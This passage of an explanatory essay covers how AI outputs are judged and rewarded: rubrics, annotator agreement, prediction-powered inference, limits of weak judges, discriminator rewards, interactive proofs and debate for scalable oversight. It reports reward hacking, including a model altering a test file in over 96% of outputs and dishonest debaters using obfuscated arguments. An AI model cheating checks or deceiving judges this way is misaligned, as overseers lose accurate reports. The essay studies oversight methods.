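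*Particularists*, including Chisholm, start from particular judgments. They are surer that they have hands than of any theory of knowledge, so they reject a theory that implies otherwise. Some methods for writing rubrics similarly start from experts' particular judgments. *Co-ReAct* (2026) has a model write a rubric, ranks possible actions by it, and rewards the model for how well the ranking matches the experts' ranking. Perfect agreement earns 1, a random ranking 0.5 on average, and a reversed one 0. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) learns rubrics from experts' comments in the margins of a text.

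This approach inherits the experts' mistakes, and their judgments may be consistent with more than one criterion. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) had two models each derive a constitution from the same set of human preferences. DeepSeek's principles were largely about showing understanding and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's were more about practical advice and inviting the user to say more. The two constitutions predicted new human choices almost equally well, with 65.7% and 66.0% accuracy. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so both left much of what people wanted unexplained.

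*Methodists* start from a general method, as empiricists do when they accept only what experience supports. Constitutional AI is methodist in this sense because it starts from principles and derives verdicts from them. The principles themselves need justification. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) offers tests for a constitution, such as clarity, coherence, fairness and general acceptance, but someone who rejects a principle may also reject these tests or weigh them differently. The same regress arises in practice in *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), which improves rubrics by having a language model compare them and acknowledges that this model may misjudge answers whose quality it can't verify.

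Nelson Goodman and John Rawls proposed adjusting rules and judgments to each other. People give up a rule that leads to a verdict they can't accept, or a verdict that breaks a rule they aren't willing to change. Rawls called the result *reflective equilibrium*. Bai and colleagues did a little of this when they rewrote the principles behind replies they found preachy. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* did too. It compared the model's answers during training and used the comparisons to add new rubric items, which improved on fixed human rubrics.

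Mutual adjustment is probably the best of these approaches for training, because it lets developers correct both a badly written rule and a careless label. It doesn't guarantee a unique result, since a person who starts out strongly committed to candour and one who starts out committed to kindness may both revise their views carefully and still settle on different ones. Sceptics conclude that nobody can justify any standard. Developers can't suspend judgment, because a training run needs a reward, but they can publish the criterion and say who chose it.

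### How far people agree

Human judgment would be a poor standard for automated judges if people rarely agreed. In 2022, InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, while Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63%. The automated judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 when compared with medical and scientific graders. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Human experts also disagree with each other, and their scores on similar rubrics fall in the same range, so replacing one expert with a panel member might add little disagreement. The panel members could still share a bias that experts don't have.

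Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each annotator independently gets 16% of them wrong. Two annotators then agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 16% of annotators hold the opposite view on every comparison. Two annotators drawn at random again agree about 73% of the time. Majority voting would improve the labels in the first case but remove the minority's view from them in the second.

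Asking annotators the same questions again helps to distinguish random mistakes from firm views. Annotators who make random mistakes would agree with their own earlier answers only 73% of the time, while those with firm views would repeat them. Showing annotators new evidence also helps, because it can correct a false belief but may leave a preference unchanged.

Some answers reflect neither a mistake nor a firm view. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that wording may affect how many people endorse them. It suggests testing pairs such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users", which it treats as logically equivalent. The two are not quite equivalent, since honesty may require volunteering bad news, while a system can avoid deceiving anyone by saying nothing, so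 a patient might well endorse only one of them.

### Audit-then-score

Experts can also be wrong about facts more often than their credentials suggest. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists who had published in the relevant fields to check claims in long AI-written research reports. The specialists chose the reports they felt most confident about. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, most of them made by inserting an error into a real sentence. The specialists got 60.8% of these right.

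The researchers then tried a procedure they call *audit-then-score*:

1. A model checks every claim and compares its verdicts with the benchmark's current labels.
2. Where they differ, the model submits its verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. An auditor, who may be an expert or another model, compares this case with the reasons for the existing label.
4. If the challenge is stronger, the auditor changes the label. Only then does the model receive its score.

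Over four rounds with increasingly capable models, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an auditor can focus on comparing two worked-out cases instead of finding all the evidence alone. This change of role plausibly helped the experts, but it can't account for the whole improvement, because the models also supplied better evidence in each round.

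Four in five hidden claims were unsupported, so anyone who rejected every claim would have scored 80%. The experts, at 60.8%, must therefore have missed many of the inserted errors, and the score of 90.9% is only 10.9 points better than rejecting everything. Deliberately inserted errors may also be easier or harder to find than the ones models make on their own.

Nobody audits a claim when the model and the benchmark make the same mistake about it, so the procedure misses those errors. A persuasive but wrong challenge is more damaging, because it corrupts the label and raises the score of the model that made it. Huang and colleagues keep old versions of the benchmark, record each change and retest auditors on hidden claims, which makes such errors easier to trace.

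*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes correcting an error in a benchmark from changing the task. If a reference answer was wrong, developers can correct it and rescore the old responses. One set of airline problems, however, did not say which of several permitted ways to allocate baggage was preferable. Adding a rule to choose the cheapest resolves the ambiguity but creates a new task, so models have to answer again. Ranking candour above calm would also change the task. A challenger could use the medical literature to show that a reply gets the symptoms of diabetes wrong, but not to show how much a patient's peace of mind is worth.

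### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want to rely much less on human verdicts. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to what they call human prejudgment, in which a person scores an action before seeing its consequences. If an expert underrates an unfamiliar idea, the system cannot discover that it works. They would take rewards from the environment. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results.

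The case is strong wherever experts predict something that can be measured later. If doctors expect a treatment to work but patients get worse, the patients' condition is better evidence than the doctors' opinion. Silver also argues, in a talk reported by Physics World, that giving a system existing human knowledge does not settle how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

Someone still has to choose what to measure. For the tired user, a developer could measure whether he sees a doctor within a month, how anxious he feels that evening, or how healthy he is in five years. The candid reply may do best on one measure and the calm reply on another, so choosing which measure to reward settles the dispute that the two rules left open, even if every measurement is accurate. The choice also affects how a system might cheat. An assistant rewarded for low anxiety can hide a diagnosis, and one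 rewarded for medical appointments can frighten healthy people into making them.

Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this objection by suggesting that a neural network could combine many measurements according to the user's goal and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. A person would still choose the goal, while most of the feedback would come from the world. But the reward would then be partly a learned model of what the user wants, with the weaknesses of any learned judge. A user can also be satisfied because the system concealed something from her.

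Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares David Silver and Richard Sutton's expectation that reinforcement learning will become much more central to AI. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he strongly disagrees that they know, even in outline, how to make such systems follow human commands or care about human welfare. The blog post *Experience Is More Than Reward* accepts the value of measured outcomes but objects that people also learn a great deal from each other through language. For example, a patient can tell an assistant that she would rather hear bad news with her daughter in the room, a preference that no sleep tracker or heart monitor would have recorded.

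## How much human checking is still needed

Some information can only come from a person, but in many other cases developers can reduce the number of human judgments they use. The number needed depends on the purpose. A few hundred may be enough to estimate how often a model is right, whether it produces ten thousand outputs or ten million. Developers can often train a model with human answers to only a fraction of the training problems. For work that is too long or too hard for people to check, computer scientists have designed procedures in which a person answers only a few questions about the work.

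### Correcting a judge with a small human sample

A developer who wants to know what share of a model's outputs people would accept can ask a judge model cheaply, but the judge may be biased. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-powered inference*, combine many automated verdicts with a few human ones:

1. The judge scores a large number of outputs, and the developer averages its verdicts.
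2. People and the judge both score a small random sample.
3. The developer averages the human score minus the judge's score over this sample and adds the result to the first average.

Suppose an automated judge approves 82% of 10,000 outputs. On 200 other outputs that people also check, it wrongly approves 20 (10%) and wrongly rejects 4 (2%), so its approval rate on that sample is 8 percentage points too high. Subtracting 8 points from 82% gives a corrected estimate of 74%.

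The correction also makes the human sample go further. The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge's verdict)/10,000 + Var(human − judge)/200 = 0.1476/10,000 + 0.1136/200 ≈ 0.00058,

which gives a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points. With the 200 human checks alone, the variance would be 0.74 · 0.26/200, or 0.00096, and the margin 6.1 points. People would have to check about 330 outputs to match the corrected estimate without the judge.

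Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human checks. Even with a million automated verdicts instead of 10,000, the estimate would be only as precise as one based on about 339 human checks alone. The number of human checks needed therefore depends on the precision the developer wants and hardly at all on how much the model produces. A margin of error of 2 points would take about 1,270 checks with this automated judge and 1,850 without it.

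Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method gives valid confidence intervals however bad the automated predictions are. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human-labelled images with the method and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, the reduction was smaller, from 900 labels to 764. When they treated the predictions as true, the confidence interval missed the right value in every case they tried.

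The basic guarantee requires that both samples be drawn at random from the same population, and training breaks this condition. If a model learns to exploit the judge, wrong approvals might rise from 10% of outputs to 20%, and a developer who still subtracted last month's correction of 8 points would overestimate the model's accuracy by 10 points. People therefore have to check new outputs whenever the model has changed substantially.

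A small sample also gives little information about rare failures. If people check 200 outputs and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, they would have to check about 30,000 outputs and find no failures. They can look first at outputs a judge flags, but this finds only the failures the judge detects.

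### A judge no better than the model it judges

Developers most want cheap evaluation for their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that when a model is better than its judge, using human labels to correct the judge's scores can at most halve the number of labels needed. If the desired precision would take 1,000 human checks without a judge, the developer still needs at least 500 with one.

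They prove that automated verdicts, however many there are, multiply the value of the human sample by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the example above, ρ² is 0.45 and the limit is 1.8, so 200 human checks could be worth at most 364. A refined version of the method, which gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative, reaches 359 with the 10,000 verdicts.

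An example shows why a judge no better than the model has a low correlation. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge grades 900 of the answers correctly, making 100 mistakes. If the judge accepts 30 of the model's 100 wrong answers, its other 70 mistakes must be right answers that it rejected. It also rejects the remaining 70 wrong answers, so half of its 140 rejections are mistaken. The share is the same for any other number of wrong answers accepted. Even a judge that rejects all 100 wrong answers must also reject 100 right ones, which gives a ρ² of 0.44 and again a limit of 1.8. If the judge is less accurate than the model, more than half of its rejections are mistaken.

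The theorem assumes that every output is either right or wrong and that people check a uniformly random sample. It also assumes that the correction is right on average and does not use information about which questions the judge finds hard. The judge must be right at least half the time, but no more often than the model it judges. For judges that give probabilities instead of yes or no, Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit only for prediction-powered inference.

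A better judge can save more human checking. If it makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises to 2/ε. The judge in the first example is wrong about 12% of the outputs and the model fails on 26%, so the limit is 4.3, but the actual saving was well below that. Dorner and colleagues also found limited savings on a multiple-choice test and a set of chatbot comparisons, where the possible factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Their judges date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends on relative ability, so it applies equally to a new judge and a newer model.

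Without human checks, a judge can rank a worse model above a better one. For example, a judge might be able to answer 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, while model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and model B gets the 80 right plus 10 more. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, while B shares only 10 and scores 90. Even a judge that agrees with people on 90% of a model's outputs can misstate the model's score by up to 10 points in either direction, which is often more than the gap between leading models.

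The theorem covers any cheap source of verdicts, so crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model also save at most half of the expert labels. The limit does not apply where checking an output is much easier than producing it, as with a proof in Lean once people have reviewed the formal statement. Developers can divide outputs into groups and correct each group separately, though this rarely saved more than half the labels in Dorner and colleagues' tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate and allows them to differ between groups.

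### Buying true answers where votes are unreliable

Unlike an estimate of average accuracy, a training run can leave out problems that have no reliable verdict. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) uses this to improve on majority-vote rewards, which can collapse when wrong votes reinforce themselves. The training software obtains the true answers to at most 20% of the problems and chooses which ones as training proceeds.

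Choosing well requires an estimate of how much a true answer would change the update. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, voting gave weights of +1 to the four answers of 308 and −1 to the other four, while the true answer gave +1.73 to the two right ones and −0.58 to the other six. Wang and colleagues measure the distance between the two lists of weights as the square root of the sum of squared differences, which here is 5.0. If none of the eight answers had been right, all the true weights would be zero and the distance would be 2.8. A purchased answer is therefore worth more when some of the model's answers are right but outvoted than when none are right.

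The software can't calculate this distance before it buys the answer, so it trains two small classifiers to predict it. They use the spread of the model's answers, their lengths and the network's internal activations:

1. The first classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is right. The most reliable problems keep their voted answer, with a weight reduced in proportion to the remaining doubt.
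2. The second estimates the distance for the other problems, and the software buys true answers where the estimate is highest.
3. The software leaves the remaining problems out of the update.
4. Each purchased answer becomes a training example for both classifiers.

The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks for three Qwen3 base models:

| Source of the answers | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
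|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen at random, votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true answers chosen by the classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true answers | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying answers at random brought almost no benefit, because wrong votes on the other problems still misled the model. With the simpler selection methods, training on the bought answers alone worked better than adding votes for the remaining problems. The classifiers closed 55% to 88% of the gap between votes and full labelling. The smallest model did as well with a 40% budget as with all the answers.

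The purchases were simulated, since the data already contained every answer. Wang and colleagues also define success by the best version of the model during the run. A developer needs test problems with known answers to find that version, and the 20% doesn't include these.

*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several related methods on Qwen3-8B-Base. The most successful, GeoMin, uses labelled problems to find patterns in the network's activations for right and wrong answers, then keeps the votes on unlabelled problems that fit the same pattern. With true answers to 10% of the problems, it reached 47.9% on mathematics and 69.5% on general reasoning, compared with 46.7% and 69.0% for training on all the answers. Such a small lead could be due to chance, but the model evidently lost little from having only a tenth of the labels.

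Another test of these methods used 500 labelled loan applications and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The results were scaled so that training on the labelled applications alone scored 100. Adding the unlabelled ones with majority votes lowered the score to 97, while adding them with GeoMin raised it to 114. The company involved withheld the absolute scores, so it's hard to tell how much the improvement matters to a borrower.

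Human labels can also be wrong, and a model's answers during training can reveal some of the errors. Another method in the same study replaces a label with the model's majority answer if that answer stays the same and keeps gaining support. This raised the mathematics score by 6.4 points when half of the labels were wrong answers that the model tended to give, but it helped little when 90% of the labels were wrong.

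These savings of 80% or 90% are compatible with the limit that Dorner and colleagues proved, because that limit applies to measuring a model's accuracy. A model can still learn when its training skips doubtful problems, but an accuracy estimate that skips them is likely to be too high. To find out whether the training worked, developers need true answers to the test problems, and a judge no better than the model can reduce the number needed by at most half.

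### Human demonstrations combined with a verifier

People can also contribute examples of good work instead of verdicts. A test suite can establish that a patch works, but a programmer may also want it to change as little as possible. In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, added this kind of preference to RLVR without writing a rule for it. They train a second model, the *discriminator*, to tell human outputs from the model's outputs. The reward is

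(1 if the verifier accepts the output, otherwise 0) × D,

where D is the discriminator's probability that a person produced the output. A failed patch earns nothing however human it looks. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so a habit that becomes suspiciously common in the model's outputs starts to lose reward.

In the first experiment, the model learned from 22,000 faulty programs with human repairs. Its success rate rose from 50% to 65%, about the same as with the verifier alone. But the model trained only on the verifier rewrote whole programs, despite an instruction not to, while the model trained with the human repairs made small changes like those in the repairs. Training on the discriminator alone also kept the changes small but did not raise the success rate, so the model learned the style of a good repair from the examples much better than it learned correctness.

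In the second experiment, models wrote stories and a language model verified each one by comparing it with a human story. A different judge, GPT-5.5, preferred the trained model's stories to human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%. Training without the discriminator gave a slightly higher rate, but more than half of those stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

The third experiment used a verifier that the model could cheat. The model had to reach a target number by arithmetic and return its solution with the test file, which it could alter. With the discriminator, it solved about 60% of the problems honestly, up from 20%, and cheated in about 1% of its outputs. With only a KL penalty, it cheated more than 96% of the time.

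The discriminator worked even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. An ideal discriminator gives an output a probability of h/(h + m) of being a demonstration, where h is how common that kind of output is among the demonstrations and m is how common it is among the model's accepted outputs. If 90% of the accepted outputs contain cheating, an output with cheating gets 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1, and an honest one gets 0.9. A model that can honestly solve one problem in five then gets an average reward of 0.18 by trying to solve problems honestly and 0.10 by cheating.

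The demonstrations in this third experiment came from OpenAI's model o4-mini, so the result shows the value of mostly honest examples, not specifically human ones. The method also needs many examples. People had already written the program repairs and 25,000 stories for other purposes, but many specialized tasks have no such collection. Developers must also choose what information to give the discriminator. When it received the full stories, it relied heavily on their length and training became unstable, so Damani and colleagues switched to summaries of plot, style and tone.

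### Checking a program with the program's own answers

Demonstrations don't help if nobody can do the task. Theoretical computer scientists have studied how a weak checker can test a stronger, untrusted party. In *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan defined a *program checker* for a function f. The checker receives a program P and an input x, and may run P on other inputs. If P is right on every input, the checker should accept P's answer on x. If P's answer on x is wrong, the checker should report a fault with high probability.

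One of their examples concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. If P claims that graphs G and H are isomorphic, the checker can use further questions to P to build the renaming step by step, then test it. If P claims that they are not isomorphic, the checker works differently:

1. It secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, then shuffles the names of the points in the chosen graph.
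2. It asks P whether the shuffled graph is isomorphic to G.
3. It reports a fault unless P says yes for a shuffled G and no for a shuffled H.

A correct program always passes. If G and H are isomorphic, a shuffled G looks exactly like a shuffled H, so P can only guess which graph the checker chose. It passes each round with probability 1/2, so repeated rounds soon expose it, as in Freivalds' test, without the checker having to solve the problem itself.

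In an *interactive proof*, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a *verifier* with little computing power questions a *prover* with unlimited computing power. Unlike a program, which answers a question the same way whatever the checker asked before, the prover can adapt its false answers to earlier questions, which makes it harder to catch. The verifier can choose its questions at random.

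For example, let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, and suppose the prover claims a total for g over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 4. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The correct formula is 4x, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. A prover who claims a total of 5 has to send a false formula whose values add up to 5, such as 3x + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so if the verifier picks x at random from 101 possible values, the false formula almost certainly gives the wrong value at that x. The prover must then defend a false claim about a sum with one fewer variable.

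After one round for each variable, the verifier calculates g once, at a random point, and compares the result with the last claim. With 30 variables, the sum has over a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds and one value of g. Adi Shamir extended this method in 1990 to prove that interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory, even if solving it takes an extremely long time.

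Both theories assume that mathematics already defines the right answer. The graph checker relies on the definition of "isomorphic", and checking the sum relies on the formula for g. Neither theory can be used to check whether a reply to a patient is kind, because kindness has no mathematical definition.

### Debate with a person as the judge

Debate uses human judgment instead of a formula. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models argue for different answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. In the original theory, however, an honest debater might need an infeasible amount of computation to win.

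*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for a person to check every step in many tasks. For example, a person deciding whether 1,000 medical trials support a treatment could judge the quality of each trial and then count the good ones on each side, but that might take months. In a debate, model A writes out a full record of this procedure, including its prediction of the person's verdict on each trial. Model B then names one entry as wrong, and the person judges only that entry. B can carry out the procedure itself, so it can find any verdict that A has misreported.

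The honest debater's work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the procedure, even if the dishonest debater has far more computing power. The number of questions the person must answer stays constant. If the person's verdicts vary from one time to the next, the debaters argue about probabilities, and the person may have to answer more questions if small changes in those probabilities would strongly affect the conclusion.

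In this theory, the right answer is whatever the person would conclude after completing the whole procedure. The person must therefore be able to judge each small question, and someone must know how to break the large question down. Debate would reproduce any prejudice that affects all of the person's verdicts. It would also give different results for a judge who values candour and one who values calm.

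### Obfuscated arguments and the prover-estimator reply

Many arguments do not follow a procedure that the opponent can repeat. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater can exploit this with an *obfuscated argument*. The argument has many plausible steps, at least one of which is wrong, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake. If the argument has 100 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks one step at random will find nothing wrong 99% of the time.

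In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras change the opponent's task. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks one and says whether its probability should be higher or lower. They repeat this on the chosen claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

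The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can give each of the 100 steps a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is then only 37%. A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't tell which estimate to attack. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

One of these assumptions is *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. The chain of 100 steps isn't stable, since raising each probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all of them hold from 37% to 90%. An honest prover with a sound argument of this form might lose because a person can hardly tell 99% from 99.9%. It would need a more stable argument, such as several separate lines of evidence that each support the conclusion. The theorem doesn't show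 that every true claim has such an argument, and long mathematical proofs are an obvious worry because a single wrong step is fatal.

### Experiments with debate

Most debate experiments have used reading comprehension, with debaters who can see a story and a judge who can't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people act as both debaters and judges. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% when they had only the question. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

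These gains depend partly on the hidden text. The debaters could quote from it, and software marked the genuine quotations, so the judges received facts as well as arguments. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of tasks in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat a single consultant on all of them when the consultant argued for a randomly assigned answer. Compared with a judge who answered without help, debate improved results when the judge lacked the text, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

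Training models to win debates seems to help somewhat. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that it raised a judge model's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while training a single consultant to persuade had no such benefit. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who already had strong opinions about COVID-19 judged factual claims more accurately after hearing two opposing AI advisers than after hearing one. The debates also helped some sceptics who had started out wrong.

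None of these experiments reproduces the theory's conditions. The judge usually reads the whole exchange instead of one disputed step, so each verdict may take longer than assigning a simple label. A wrong reading of a short story is also fairly easy to refute with a quotation, which leaves little room for the obfuscated arguments that worry theorists.
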